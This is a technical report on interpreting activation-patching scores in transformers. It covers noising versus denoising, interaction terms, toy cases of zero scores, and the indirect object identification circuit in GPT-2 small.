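# Interpreting activation patching when a component's effect depends on the components that read it

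## What activation patching measures

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network a behaviour depends on. An experimenter runs the network on one input and stores the intermediate values it computes, then runs it on a second input and replaces one intermediate value with its stored counterpart. The score of the patched part is how much this changes the output. Researchers also call the technique interchange intervention, causal tracing or causal mediation analysis. It is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithms a trained network carries out.

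The score takes little compute to obtain but some care to interpret, because the later parts of the network recompute their values after the overwrite and may pass the change on, be unaffected by it, or offset it. Most of what researchers know about this problem comes from studying transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, so this report describes the parts of a transformer first.

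### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score as the possible next one. Inside a transformer, each position has its own vector. The running example here is GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, whose vectors have 768 numbers. Each vector starts as the sum of an embedding for the token and an embedding for its position, and each layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Components read from it through a linear projection and write to it by adding a vector.

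Here, a component is any part of the network that an experimenter can patch on its own, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or a direction in activation space. A consumer is a later component, or the final output step, that reads what an earlier component wrote.

Each layer works in two stages. With $x$ for the stream that enters the layer, and leaving normalisation aside for a moment,

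$$z = x + \sum_j h_j(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = z + \mathrm{MLP}(z).$$

The $h_j$ are the attention heads, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small. They run in parallel on the same input, so no head reads the output of another head in its own layer. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) comes after them and reads their output.

Attention heads are the only components that carry information from one position to another. At position $i$ a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector at every position up to and including $i$. A softmax (a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights summing to one) converts the comparisons into attention weights $A_{ik}$, and the head writes

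$$h(x)_i = \sum_k A_{ik}\, W_{OV}\, x_k .$$

Two products of weight matrices therefore describe an attention head. The query-key matrix determines where the head attends, and the output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it writes when it attends there. Elhage and colleagues stress that these operations are separable. This matters for patching because a change in an earlier component can alter what a head copies, by reaching its values, or where it copies from, by reaching its queries and keys.

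An MLP layer processes each position separately. It usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. In GPT-2, the function's output is near zero for clearly negative inputs and near the input for clearly positive ones.

After the last layer, the model applies LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the stream's 768 numbers, divides by a measure of their spread and applies a learned linear map. The unembedding matrix, which has one vector per vocabulary token, then turns the normalised stream into token scores called logits, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model also applies a LayerNorm before every attention layer and every MLP. Even the final step is not purely additive, because the divisor depends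 on the whole vector, so a component's contribution to a logit shrinks when other components make the stream larger.

### A patching experiment, step by step

Take the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small continues it with "Mary". To find out whether one particular attention head matters for that answer, an experimenter can proceed much as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, lay out:

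1. Choose a clean prompt, which shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which matches it token for token but does not. Here the corrupted prompt could be "Alice and Bob went to the store; Charlie gave a drink to", where no name repeats and nothing singles out one answer.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and cache its activations.
3. Run the model on the clean prompt as far as the chosen head. Discard the head's output at the last position and insert the cached vector.
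4. Let the run finish. The MLP of that layer, every later layer, the final LayerNorm and the unembedding all compute their values from the altered stream.
5. Compare the output with that of the untouched clean run, restore the head, and repeat for the next component.

The experiment traces only what differs between the two prompts. Both are in English, have three names in the same places, and call for a name at the end. The parts of the network that handle these shared features compute roughly the same thing in both runs, so swapping their activations has little effect. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a question about the Colosseum. Patching in activations from the Italian version of the question locates the components that track the language, while patching in activations from the same question about the Louvre locates those that track the landmark.

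The usual outcome measure is the logit difference, the score for the right answer minus the score for a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". A component that raises every name's score equally does not affect it. The measure also suits the architecture, because each component adds a vector to the stream and so, up to the normalisation, adds some amount to the difference. By contrast, Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. But the logit difference can mislead when the corrupted prompt merely swaps the roles of the two names, so that the difference starts out negative. A patch that disrupts the model and flattens all its scores then raises the difference to zero, which looks like half a recovery. Inspecting the two logits separately exposes this.

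The steps above describe patching in the noising direction: a corrupted value goes into the clean run. Denoising is the reverse, a clean value in the corrupted run. With $Y$ for the logit difference and $M$ for the component,

$$\text{noising effect} = Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{clean run, } M \text{ corrupted}),$$

$$\text{denoising effect} = Y(\text{corrupted run, } M \text{ clean}) - Y(\text{corrupted}).$$

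Noising tests whether the component's clean value is necessary for the behaviour, while denoising tests whether that value is enough to restore the behaviour. The two results can differ greatly for the same head.

Ablation is an older method related to patching that replaces an activation to remove its information. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average over a set of reference prompts, and resample ablation with the component's value on some other input. When that input is the matched corrupted prompt, resample ablation is the same as noising.

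*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the study that mapped the running case, got noisy results from zero ablation. The researchers suspected that later components rely on the average activation as a constant offset, so they switched to mean ablation, which keeps only what is constant across the reference prompts. They used reference prompts with three different names, because every prompt like the one about Mary and John repeats a name, and the average would have kept that information. They also averaged within each sentence template to preserve the grammar. A mean activation is generally a vector that no actual input produces, a drawback that Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*.

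### The score depends on the rest of the model

Step 4 of the procedure decides what the result means. Write $h$ and $h'$ for the component's clean and corrupted outputs, $r$ for everything else in the stream at that point of the clean run, and $\Psi$ for all the computation between there and the logit difference. In the notation of Vaidvanathan and colleagues, slightly simplified, the noising effect is

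$$\Psi(r + h) - \Psi(r + h').$$

The score depends on $r$ because $\Psi$ contains softmaxes, neurons and normalisations, which are nonlinear. It therefore describes the component together with the later components that read it. The same change in the same head can move the output a lot, a little or in the opposite direction, depending on what else is in the stream and what the later components do with it. If $\Psi$ were linear, $r$ would cancel and the score would depend only on the vector $h - h'$ and a fixed set of weights, so it would measure the component's own importance on a given pair of prompts.

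The measured effect also depends on the prompts. L5H5 (layer 5, head 5, both counted from zero) is one of the heads that detect repeated words. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that with the three-name corruption, it has the second-largest noising effect of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. When the corrupted prompt instead swaps the two names, L5H5 drops out of the top 26. A name is then repeated in both the clean and corrupted runs, so much of what the head contributes is the same in each, and patching it changes little.

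### The running case: indirect object identification

The sentence about Mary and John is an example of indirect object identification, or IOI. An opening clause introduces two people, a second clause names one of them again as the subject (S), and the model should complete the sentence with the other, the indirect object (IO). Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, each a single token long so that positions line up. On 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 favoring the indirect object over the subject. It gave the indirect object the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

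A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 attention heads in seven groups do something close to this. The table shows what each group does in the example sentence. L9H9 means layer 9, head 9. Numbering starts at zero, so the layers run from 0 to 11.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
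| Previous-token heads | L2H2, L4H11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it, "went" |
| Duplicate-token heads | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and write where the first one was |
| Induction heads | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Attend from the second "John" to "went", using what the previous-token heads left there, and also signal the repetition |
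| S-inhibition heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Attend from the last word to the second "John" and write a signal that turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Attend from the last word to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | L10H7, L11H10 | Attend as the name movers do, but lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Do little of the copying normally, and take over some of it when an experimenter removes the name movers |

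Some of the groups are less clearly defined than others. L0H10, L5H8 and L5H9 have diffuse attention patterns, and Wang and colleagues label them "fuzzy". Only four of the eight backup heads behave like name movers, and the team describes the cutoff for membership as arbitrary. The purpose of the negative name movers is uncertain, but they might hedge the prediction, which would lower the model's loss when it is confidently wrong.

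One experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how a patch takes effect through the components that read the patched output. The S-inhibition heads carry two signals about the repeated name, a name signal (which name it is) and a position signal (where it first appeared). To separate them, the team built prompts in which one or both signals had changed, patched the output of all four S-inhibition heads from those prompts into the clean run, and let all later components recompute. Reversing only the position signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing only the name signal lowered it to 1.77. Reversing both lowered it to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Across all six combinations, the logit difference was close to the sum of a position term of ±2.31 and a name term of ±0.99, or zero if the name was unrelated.

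The reversal happens in the name movers. After the patch, they recompute their attention, attend to the first "John" and copy it, as they would any name they attend to. The score of more than six logits for the S-inhibition heads therefore measures the effect of those heads when the name movers respond to their output. If the name movers had already been disabled, the same patch could have produced a quite different score.

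### Why GPT-2 small is still the test case

Researchers keep returning to IOI in GPT-2 small, a narrow task in a model that is tiny and old by the standards of 2026, because of how Wang and colleagues identified the circuit. They worked backwards from the output by hand, characterised each group of heads before looking for the heads that feed it, and ablated whole groups as well as single heads. They discovered the backup heads by removing all the name movers at once. Most later work ranks components by their individual scores, which takes far less work. Vaidvanathan and colleagues count IOI among the few published circuits with this kind of group-level evidence, and regard it as the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model. Because the labels for its heads do not rest on single-component scores alone, researchers can use them to check what such scores miss.

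Other work also relies on the map. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses it to test a rule about compensation found in experiments on models roughly a hundred times larger, on the grounds that the heads' roles were settled before that work began. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses the published head groups as its reference circuit.

The circuit is still incomplete. When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit, the logit difference fell by 0.46, so the 26 heads in the circuit account for 87% of the difference. That is a good result, but a greedy search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by as much as 3.09. The circuit also leaves out the MLPs. Removing the first MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference. Removing any other single MLP does little, but removing all the others together lowers the difference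 to −1.1. Some of the components that read a head's output and affect its score are therefore missing from the circuit.

The map also doesn't carry over unchanged to other networks. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differed from each other only in their random seed. All six solve IOI with at least 98.9% accuracy. For each model, they looked for the smallest set of heads whose activations, copied in from a second prompt, reliably make the model give the second prompt's answer. This set had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other five. In an earlier preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads that act directly on the output attend to neither of the two names.

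## Five ways a component can score zero

A patching score depends on the later components that read the patched output, so a score of zero can have several causes, only one of which is that the component does nothing. The invented example below shows five causes, and is far simpler than any trained network so that each score takes one line of arithmetic.

Two components, A and B, have the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. A gate, G, is 0 on both. The outcome Y stands in for the logit difference and is always 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. What varies is how the rest of the network uses A:

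1. Nothing reads A, so $Y = 2B$ (A is unread).
2. Either A or B is enough, so $Y = 2\max(A, B)$ (A is redundant).
3. A adds to the outcome, but a later component C copies A and subtracts it again. Then $Y = 2B + A - C$, with $C = A$ (A is cancelled).
4. A consumer reads A only when the gate is open, so $Y = 2B + 2AG$ (A is gated).
5. The outcome needs both A and B, so $Y = 2AB$ (A and B are jointly required).

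Noising A means setting it to 0 in the clean run, where B stays at 1, G stays at 0 and C recomputes its copy. Denoising A means setting it to 1 in the corrupted run, where B and G are both 0. Each effect is the difference from the same run without the patch.

| Case | Noising A | Denoising A | Test that settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unread | $2 - 2 = 0$ | $0 - 0 = 0$ | Inspect the weights for anything that could read A |
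| 2. Redundant | $2 - 2 = 0$ | $2 - 0 = 2$ | Patch in both directions; only denoising has an effect |
| 3. Cancelled | $2 - 2 = 0$ | $0 - 0 = 0$ | Noise A while holding C at 1; the effect is 1 |
| 4. Gated | $2 - 2 = 0$ | $0 - 0 = 0$ | Noise A on prompts where G = 1; the effect is 2 |
| 5. Jointly required | $2 - 0 = 2$ | $0 - 0 = 0$ | Patch in both directions; only noising has an effect |

An experimenter who only noises would dismiss A in four of the five cases. One who only denoises would also dismiss it in four, but not the same four. Using both directions identifies the redundant component and the jointly required one, but the other three cases still look alike because they score zero in both directions.

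### Redundant and jointly required components

The redundant and jointly required cases are Heimersheim and Nanda's OR and AND circuits, in which two components feed a third and only the third connects to the output. Noising one input of the OR circuit doesn't change the output, because the other input keeps its clean value. Denoising one input of the AND circuit doesn't change the output either, because the other input keeps its corrupted value. In both circuits, noising or denoising the third component does change the output, so a search that only noises the OR circuit or only denoises the AND circuit finds the third component but misses both inputs.

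In these circuits, the components' individual effects also don't sum to their joint effect. When A and B are redundant, each has a noising effect of 0, but noising both lowers Y by 2. When both are required, each has a noising effect of 2, but noising both still lowers Y by only 2. Neither problem arises where contributions simply add, as B's does in cases 1, 3 and 4, where B scores 2 in both directions.

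Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the AND circuit with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer, L0H0, copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer, L1N42, responds to the mixture of the two embeddings and raises the score of "Prize", and nothing else in the model affects the completion. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising the head, the neuron or either embedding breaks the completion, so all of them are necessary. Of these, only the neuron restores the completion when denoised. Restoring the head's output brings back "Nobel" but leaves a random word where "Peace" should be. The neuron's clean value already contains the result of everything before it, including the head, so it can restore the answer while the head is still corrupted.

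A different corrupted prompt would change the result. If the experimenter replaced only "Nobel" and kept "Peace", the second word would be intact in both runs, and denoising the head alone should be enough. Similarly, if B is 1 on both prompts in the toy formula, $2AB$ becomes $2A$, and A has an effect of 2 in both directions.

*Attribution Patching* (Nanda, 2023) describes such a dependence in the IOI circuit. To attend to the right name, a name mover needs a query that encodes which name is repeated and keys that encode which name is at each position, so it computes something like a logical AND. If the clean and corrupted prompts contain the same names in the same opening positions, the keys match, and patching the query information alone redirects the head. If the names also differ, the same patch fails because the keys no longer fit the query.

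The heads that detect the repetition also resemble the jointly required case. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads have denoising effects near zero with the three-name corruption, although all nine rank among the top 26 heads under noising. Their information is of little use in a run where no name repeats and the rest of the circuit lacks the input it needs.

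The frequency of exact redundancy is less certain. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects it to a standard puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, the rocks hit it at the same moment, and either would have shattered it alone. The bottle still breaks if either throw is removed, so testing one throw at a time reveals no cause. Two neurons could be redundant in the same way if each alone drove a third close to its maximum. At the time, Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so each component has a measurable share. This makes a small score more likely than an exact zero, but the practical consequence can be the same, since researchers commonly drop every component below a threshold.

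In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for these structures among the connections between components in GPT-2 small. They searched for the IOI circuit once by noising and once by denoising. They classed a connection as AND if only noising found it, as OR if only denoising found it, and as additive if both did. Then they removed either one or two connections into the same component and measured how far the model's output distribution moved. Removing one AND connection moved it about as far as removing two. Removing one OR connection moved it little, and removing two additive connections moved it much further than removing one.

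Some of this follows from the sorting, because an OR connection is by definition one that noising did not pick out. The functions of the connected heads are more informative. Chen and colleagues found that a component's OR connections came almost exclusively from heads with the same function in the published IOI circuit, while its AND connections typically came from heads with different functions. We would expect this if the heads with OR connections were interchangeable and those with AND connections supplied different inputs. However, if one of the two searches keeps many more connections than the other, some additive connections are misclassified.

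Redundancy also makes automated searches unstable. Suppose a search noises the inputs of an OR circuit one at a time and leaves an input noised if the output doesn't change. If it starts with A, the output stays the same, so the search discards A. Noising B then changes the output, so the search keeps B. If it starts with B, it keeps A instead. As we would expect, Chen and colleagues found that circuits from repeated noising searches varied more between runs than circuits from searches that used both noising and denoising.

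### A component whose effect something cancels

In case 3, A contributes 1 directly to Y, and C subtracts 1 because it copies A. When the experimenter noises A, C also falls to 0, so both contributions vanish and Y stays at 2. Denoising also fails to reveal A's contribution, because it restores the cancellation at the same time.

The experimenter can stop C from reacting by pinning it, which means holding it at its unpatched value. With C pinned at its clean value of 1, noising A gives $Y = 2 + 0 - 1 = 1$, a drop equal to A's direct contribution of 1. In the unread case, pinning any later component would leave the effect at 0. Unlike a closed gate, a cancellation can be detected with the original two prompts, provided the experimenter intervenes on more than A.

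Noising C alone gives $Y = 2 + 1 - 0 = 3$, so the outcome improves when C stops responding to the clean prompt, and C's noising effect is −1. A sweep over all components would therefore show that C does harm, but not that it does so by removing A's contribution, because C's score alone isn't enough to tell what C reads.

C depends on A, and the output Y depends on C, but Y does not depend on A. Mueller illustrates this with an example he credits to the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks, and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Someone tracing a circuit therefore cannot conclude that A strongly affects the output just because A strongly affects C and C strongly affects the output. Mueller recommends keeping some components that affect later components even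 if they barely affect the output, because otherwise a circuit can include an intermediate result without showing how the model computed it.

Complete cancellation is an extreme case, but *AtP* (2024) reports components with direct effects more than five and twelve times their total effects. A fast gradient-based approximation to patching had missed these components. Plain patching can also mislead when the total effect is not zero. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that it gives the same result whether A affects the output through C or affects it directly while C boosts or cancels the signal. Path patching distinguishes these cases by changing only what one component sends to another.

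### A consumer that neither prompt activates

In the gated case, G is 0 in both runs. A patch copies a value from one of these runs, so $AG$ stays at 0 whichever components the experimenter patches, in either direction and in any combination. The formula $2B + 2AG$ then reduces to $2B$, as in the unread case. Patching with only these two prompts therefore can't show whether A has no consumer or has one that is switched off on both prompts.

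Many parts of a transformer can act as gates. If a head's attention weight at some position is close to zero on both prompts, the head passes on almost nothing of what an earlier component wrote there. A neuron whose input is clearly negative on both prompts also passes on almost nothing.

G also scores zero, because patching it replaces 0 with 0. For much the same reason, the induction head L5H5 drops out of the top 26 when the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that the other three IOI induction heads do too.

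Collecting more pairs of the same kind does not solve the problem either. He and colleagues prove a general result about what experiments can establish about a mechanism. They define an information distance, $D^*$, as the evidence per trial that separates the true mechanism from the closest one for which the claim is false, when the experimenter divides the trials among the available experiments in the best way. A procedure that is certain to establish a true claim eventually, with an error probability of at most $\alpha$, needs on average at least

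$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. For the claim that something reads A, the unread wiring is a mechanism that makes the claim false, and every patch between the two prompts gives the same outcome for both wirings. So $D^* = 0$, and no number of trials is enough.

He and colleagues built a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain with identical input–output behaviour at the delay they tested. No number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay could distinguish the two. Recording a single interior unit, however, distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

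Ambiguity also occurs in trained networks, even without a hidden gate. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks on Boolean functions and enumerated the possible explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They used interchange interventions to test two different candidate algorithms against this network, and both matched perfectly, each in several places in the network. Passing a set of causal tests does not rule out a rival explanation that predicts the same results.

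In the toy example, the most direct remedy is to use a pair of prompts on which the gate is open. With $G = 1$ on both, the clean outcome is $2 + 2 = 4$, and noising A lowers it to 2. In the unread case, noising A still has no effect. The choice of text can also matter in a real language model. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which Guo and colleagues zeroed the output of individual attention heads in Llama-2-7B and measured the change in the model's loss, its prediction error. The change could depend on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub, and zeroing a head that was dormant on Wikipedia text did not affect the loss there. The parallel is loose, since the head itself was inactive in that experiment, whereas in the toy example A is active and its consumer is not. But an experimenter with only Wikipedia text would have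 made the same mistake in either case.

New prompts can reveal a consumer, but they cannot prove that none exists, because an untried prompt might still open a gate. Finding the right prompt is also hard without some idea of what the gate responds to. Examining the weights avoids this limitation because they are the same on every prompt. In the toy example, the formula contains the term $2AG$ whether or not G is ever 1.

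## Patch in both directions and compare

Patching a component in both directions takes less compute than any other test that separates some of the five cases. Noising a head already takes three runs. A fourth run, on the corrupted prompt with the head's clean value inserted, also gives the denoising effect. The difference between the two effects measures how much the head's influence depends on the rest of the model.

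### The four runs

Two things vary across these runs. One is the component's own output, which is either clean ($h$) or corrupted ($h'$). The other is everything else in the residual stream at that point, again either clean ($r$) or corrupted ($r'$). Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this second part the bypass, because it reaches the later layers without going through the component. For an attention head, the bypass is the stream that enters the layer plus the outputs of the other heads in that layer. For an MLP, it is the stream just after attention. With $\Psi$ for all later computation up to the logit difference, the four outcomes are:

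| | Bypass clean | Bypass corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Component clean | $\Psi(r+h)$, the clean run | $\Psi(r'+h)$, the denoised run |
| Component corrupted | $\Psi(r+h')$, the noised run | $\Psi(r'+h')$, the corrupted run |

Subtracting the lower entry from the upper one gives the noising effect in the first column and the denoising effect in the second. The interaction term is the difference between the columns:

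$$\text{interaction} = [\Psi(r+h) - \Psi(r+h')] - [\Psi(r'+h) - \Psi(r'+h')].$$

It follows at once that

$$\text{noising effect} = \text{denoising effect} + \text{interaction}.$$

This identity holds for any network by arithmetic, so only the size and sign of the interaction have to be measured. A positive interaction means the component matters more when the rest of the model has clean values, and a negative one means it matters less. In the toy example, the interaction is −2 for the redundant component, +2 for the jointly required one and 0 for the other three, so a component can have an interaction of zero even when other components read it.

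The same four outcomes also divide the total difference between the clean and corrupted runs into a sum of three terms: the denoising effect, the effect of making the bypass clean while the component stays corrupted, and the interaction. The interaction belongs jointly to the component and the bypass, so an experimenter who reports only the noising effect attributes all of it to the component, and one who reports only the denoising effect attributes none of it to the component.

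The comparison needs the same outcome measure in all four runs. For the sentence about Mary and John, that is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John", even in the runs on a corrupted prompt that mentions neither. The comparison also needs a real corrupted prompt. Mean ablation has no such prompt for the reverse patch, so it leaves the denoising effect and the interaction undefined, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out.

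### One name for two quantities

"Natural indirect effect" can refer to either direction, so comparing published scores requires checking their formulas. The term comes from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In a standard example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their health.

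Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2026) treat the clean prompt as the treatment. They call the noising effect the "natural indirect effect" (NIE) and the denoising effect the "pure indirect effect" (PIE). *Defining and estimating causal direct and indirect effects* (2015), a statistics paper on mediation, also defines the NIE by starting from the treated outcome and setting the intermediate variable back to its untreated value. But *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), an early application of the method to language models, starts from the untreated input and gives the component its treated value, which is a PIE in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' terms.

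Even that translation depends on which prompt counts as the treatment. Vig and colleagues studied gender bias with prompts such as "The nurse said that", and their treatment replaced "nurse" with "man". The untreated prompt is therefore the stereotyped one. Someone who considered that prompt clean would call the same experiment noising.

Shorter names don't make the patching direction any clearer. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks attention heads by an "average indirect effect", which is a denoising score because it is measured by restoring clean activations in corrupted runs. The safest way to describe a patching result is to name both the run that received the patch and the run that supplied the value.

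### When the interaction is small

The values of the residual stream in the four runs form a parallelogram $P$. Its sides are the change in the component's output, $\delta_M = h - h'$, and the change in the bypass, $\delta_B = r - r'$. Noising moves the stream along one of the sides parallel to $\delta_M$, and denoising moves it along the opposite side. The two effects differ only if the outcome's slope in the direction $\delta_M$ changes as the stream moves along $\delta_B$.

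A change of slope is a second derivative. Vaidyanathan and colleagues integrate it over the parallelogram and obtain

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^{\top} \bar{H}\, \delta_B,$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over $P$. This gives an upper bound:

$$|\text{interaction}| \le \|\delta_M\| \; \|\delta_B\| \; \max_{z \in P} \|\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\|.$$

The interaction can be no larger than the product of the size of the component's change, the size of the bypass's change, and the greatest curvature of the later layers anywhere between the four runs. The formula requires $\Psi$ to be smooth. The softmax, LayerNorm and neurons of GPT-2 are all smooth, as are the corresponding parts of many newer models.

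The interaction is exactly zero if the component or the bypass has the same value on both prompts. It is also zero if the effects of the two changes on the outcome add, which happens, for example, when the later layers are affine (linear plus a constant) across the four runs. A transformer comes close to this when the later heads' attention patterns and the normalisation barely change and the neurons stay in the same part of their range.

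Close prompts help because they shrink both changes. If both changes halve, the bound on the interaction falls to a quarter or less. When the changes are small, the component's own effect falls only to about half, so the interaction becomes a smaller share of the score. The bound is more useful for this reasoning than for calculation, because finding the greatest curvature of a large network is much harder than doing the fourth run.

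In an older result that fits this picture, Vig and colleagues changed a single word, such as "nurse" to "man" or "she" to "he", and found that the total effect was roughly the sum of the indirect effect, which goes through the component, and the effect that goes through everything else. The interaction is the difference between the total effect and that sum, so it must have been small. They found this surprising in such a nonlinear model, and it held less well in models trained to fill in masked words than in models that predict the next word. However, they did not compare near prompts with distant ones, and they measured a ratio of probabilities, so their result doesn't show that short edits keep the interaction small for logit differences.

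### What the comparison shows in GPT-2 small

In the IOI circuit, the interaction can be nearly as large as the effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect of patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in both directions on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each corrupted prompt used the same template as its clean counterpart, but with three new, unrelated names.

The name mover L9H9 has the largest denoising effect of any head, 2.575. Its interaction is −2.281, which leaves a noising effect of only 0.294, smaller than those of eleven other heads, all in the circuit. Another name mover, L9H6, falls from second under denoising, with an effect of 1.085, to 142nd under noising, with an effect of −0.473. Corrupting this head in the clean run improves the model's answer on average, so an experimenter who only noised would conclude that the head pushes the model away from the right name.

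Noising also underrates the four backup heads that behave like name movers. They rank between 4 and 12 under denoising and between 15 and 128 under noising. Three of the four stay within the top 21 under noising, so keeping the top 26 heads (the size of the published circuit) would still include them. The fourth, L9H0, falls to 128. Its denoising effect was only 0.076, and most heads score close to zero, so a small drop in its score lowers its rank by many places.

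The nine heads that detect the repeated name (duplicate-token, induction and previous-token) show the reverse. All nine are in the top 26 under noising, but under denoising they rank between 19th and 139th, and only L5H5 stays in the top 26. The S-inhibition head L8H6 is a more extreme case, with the largest noising effect in the model (1.214) but a denoising effect of −0.021, which ranks 133rd.

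The table gives the range of mean values within each group, in units of logit difference. It splits the backup heads into the four that act like name movers and the four that do not.

| Group | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.82 to 2.58 | −2.28 to −0.44 | −0.47 to 0.38 |
| Backup heads that act like name movers | 0.08 to 0.48 | −0.37 to −0.10 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
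| Other backup heads | −0.36 to 0.15 | −0.07 to 0.18 | −0.36 to 0.34 |
| S-inhibition heads | −0.02 to 0.25 | 0.38 to 1.24 | 0.51 to 1.21 |
| Duplicate-token heads | −0.14 to 0.00 | 0.18 to 0.54 | 0.17 to 0.54 |
| Induction heads | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.11 to 1.06 | 0.11 to 1.08 |
| Previous-token heads | −0.01 to 0.00 | 0.07 to 0.45 | 0.06 to 0.45 |
| Negative name movers | −1.61 to −0.85 | 0.02 to 0.37 | −1.25 to −0.83 |

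The name movers and backup name movers have a positive denoising effect and a negative interaction. They can raise the right name's score when little else in the run does, but they add less when the rest of the model is already working. The detecting heads and most of the S-inhibition heads have a small denoising effect and a clearly positive interaction, like the jointly required component in the toy example. The negative name movers have a negative denoising effect and a positive interaction, so they lower the right name's score in both runs, but by less in the clean one. Outside the circuit, the median interaction is about zero.

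The corrupted prompt may contribute to L9H9's large negative interaction. Denoising L9H9 adds a signal for "Mary" to a run whose prompt doesn't contain "Mary". The negative name movers lower the score of a name they attend to, so in the corrupted run they may be unable to offset the signal as they do in the clean run. Single-component scores can't test this guess because they don't show which later component reacts.

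The sign of the interaction also doesn't identify a mechanism. It is positive both for the induction heads, which the circuit needs, and for the negative name movers, which hurt performance. The denoising effect separates these two groups. A negative interaction doesn't by itself show that a backup head is redundant with the name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are intact.

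These are averages of effects that vary a lot between prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across pairs is larger than the absolute value of its mean. The exceptions are L9H9, L9H6 and the two negative name movers. The means are precise with 1,000 pairs, but a ranking based on only a handful of pairs could be very different. A mean near zero may also average out positive and negative effects on individual prompts.

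### How the corrupted prompt changes the ranking

How much noising and denoising disagree depends on the corrupted prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the disagreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, it was as low as 0.15, so the ranking from one direction was of very little use for predicting the ranking from the other.

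The bound explains why the two directions agree more for swapped names. A name repeats in both prompts, so the component and its bypass both change less. The same overlap also removes the induction heads from the top 26 under noising. The higher agreement therefore comes partly from a comparison that no longer tests the step that detects a repeated name, so good agreement between the directions does not mean that the experiment has found more of the circuit.

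The corrupted prompt thus determines what patching traces. Heimersheim and Nanda list several possible corrupted prompts for the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". The table abbreviates each prompt to its three names.

| Corrupted prompt | What patching traces |
|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is the indirect object, and where it stands |
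| Mary and John … Mary | Which name is the indirect object, but not where it stands, since it is second in both prompts |
| John and Mary … Alice | Whether a name repeats at all |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All of these, so that every relevant component can show up |

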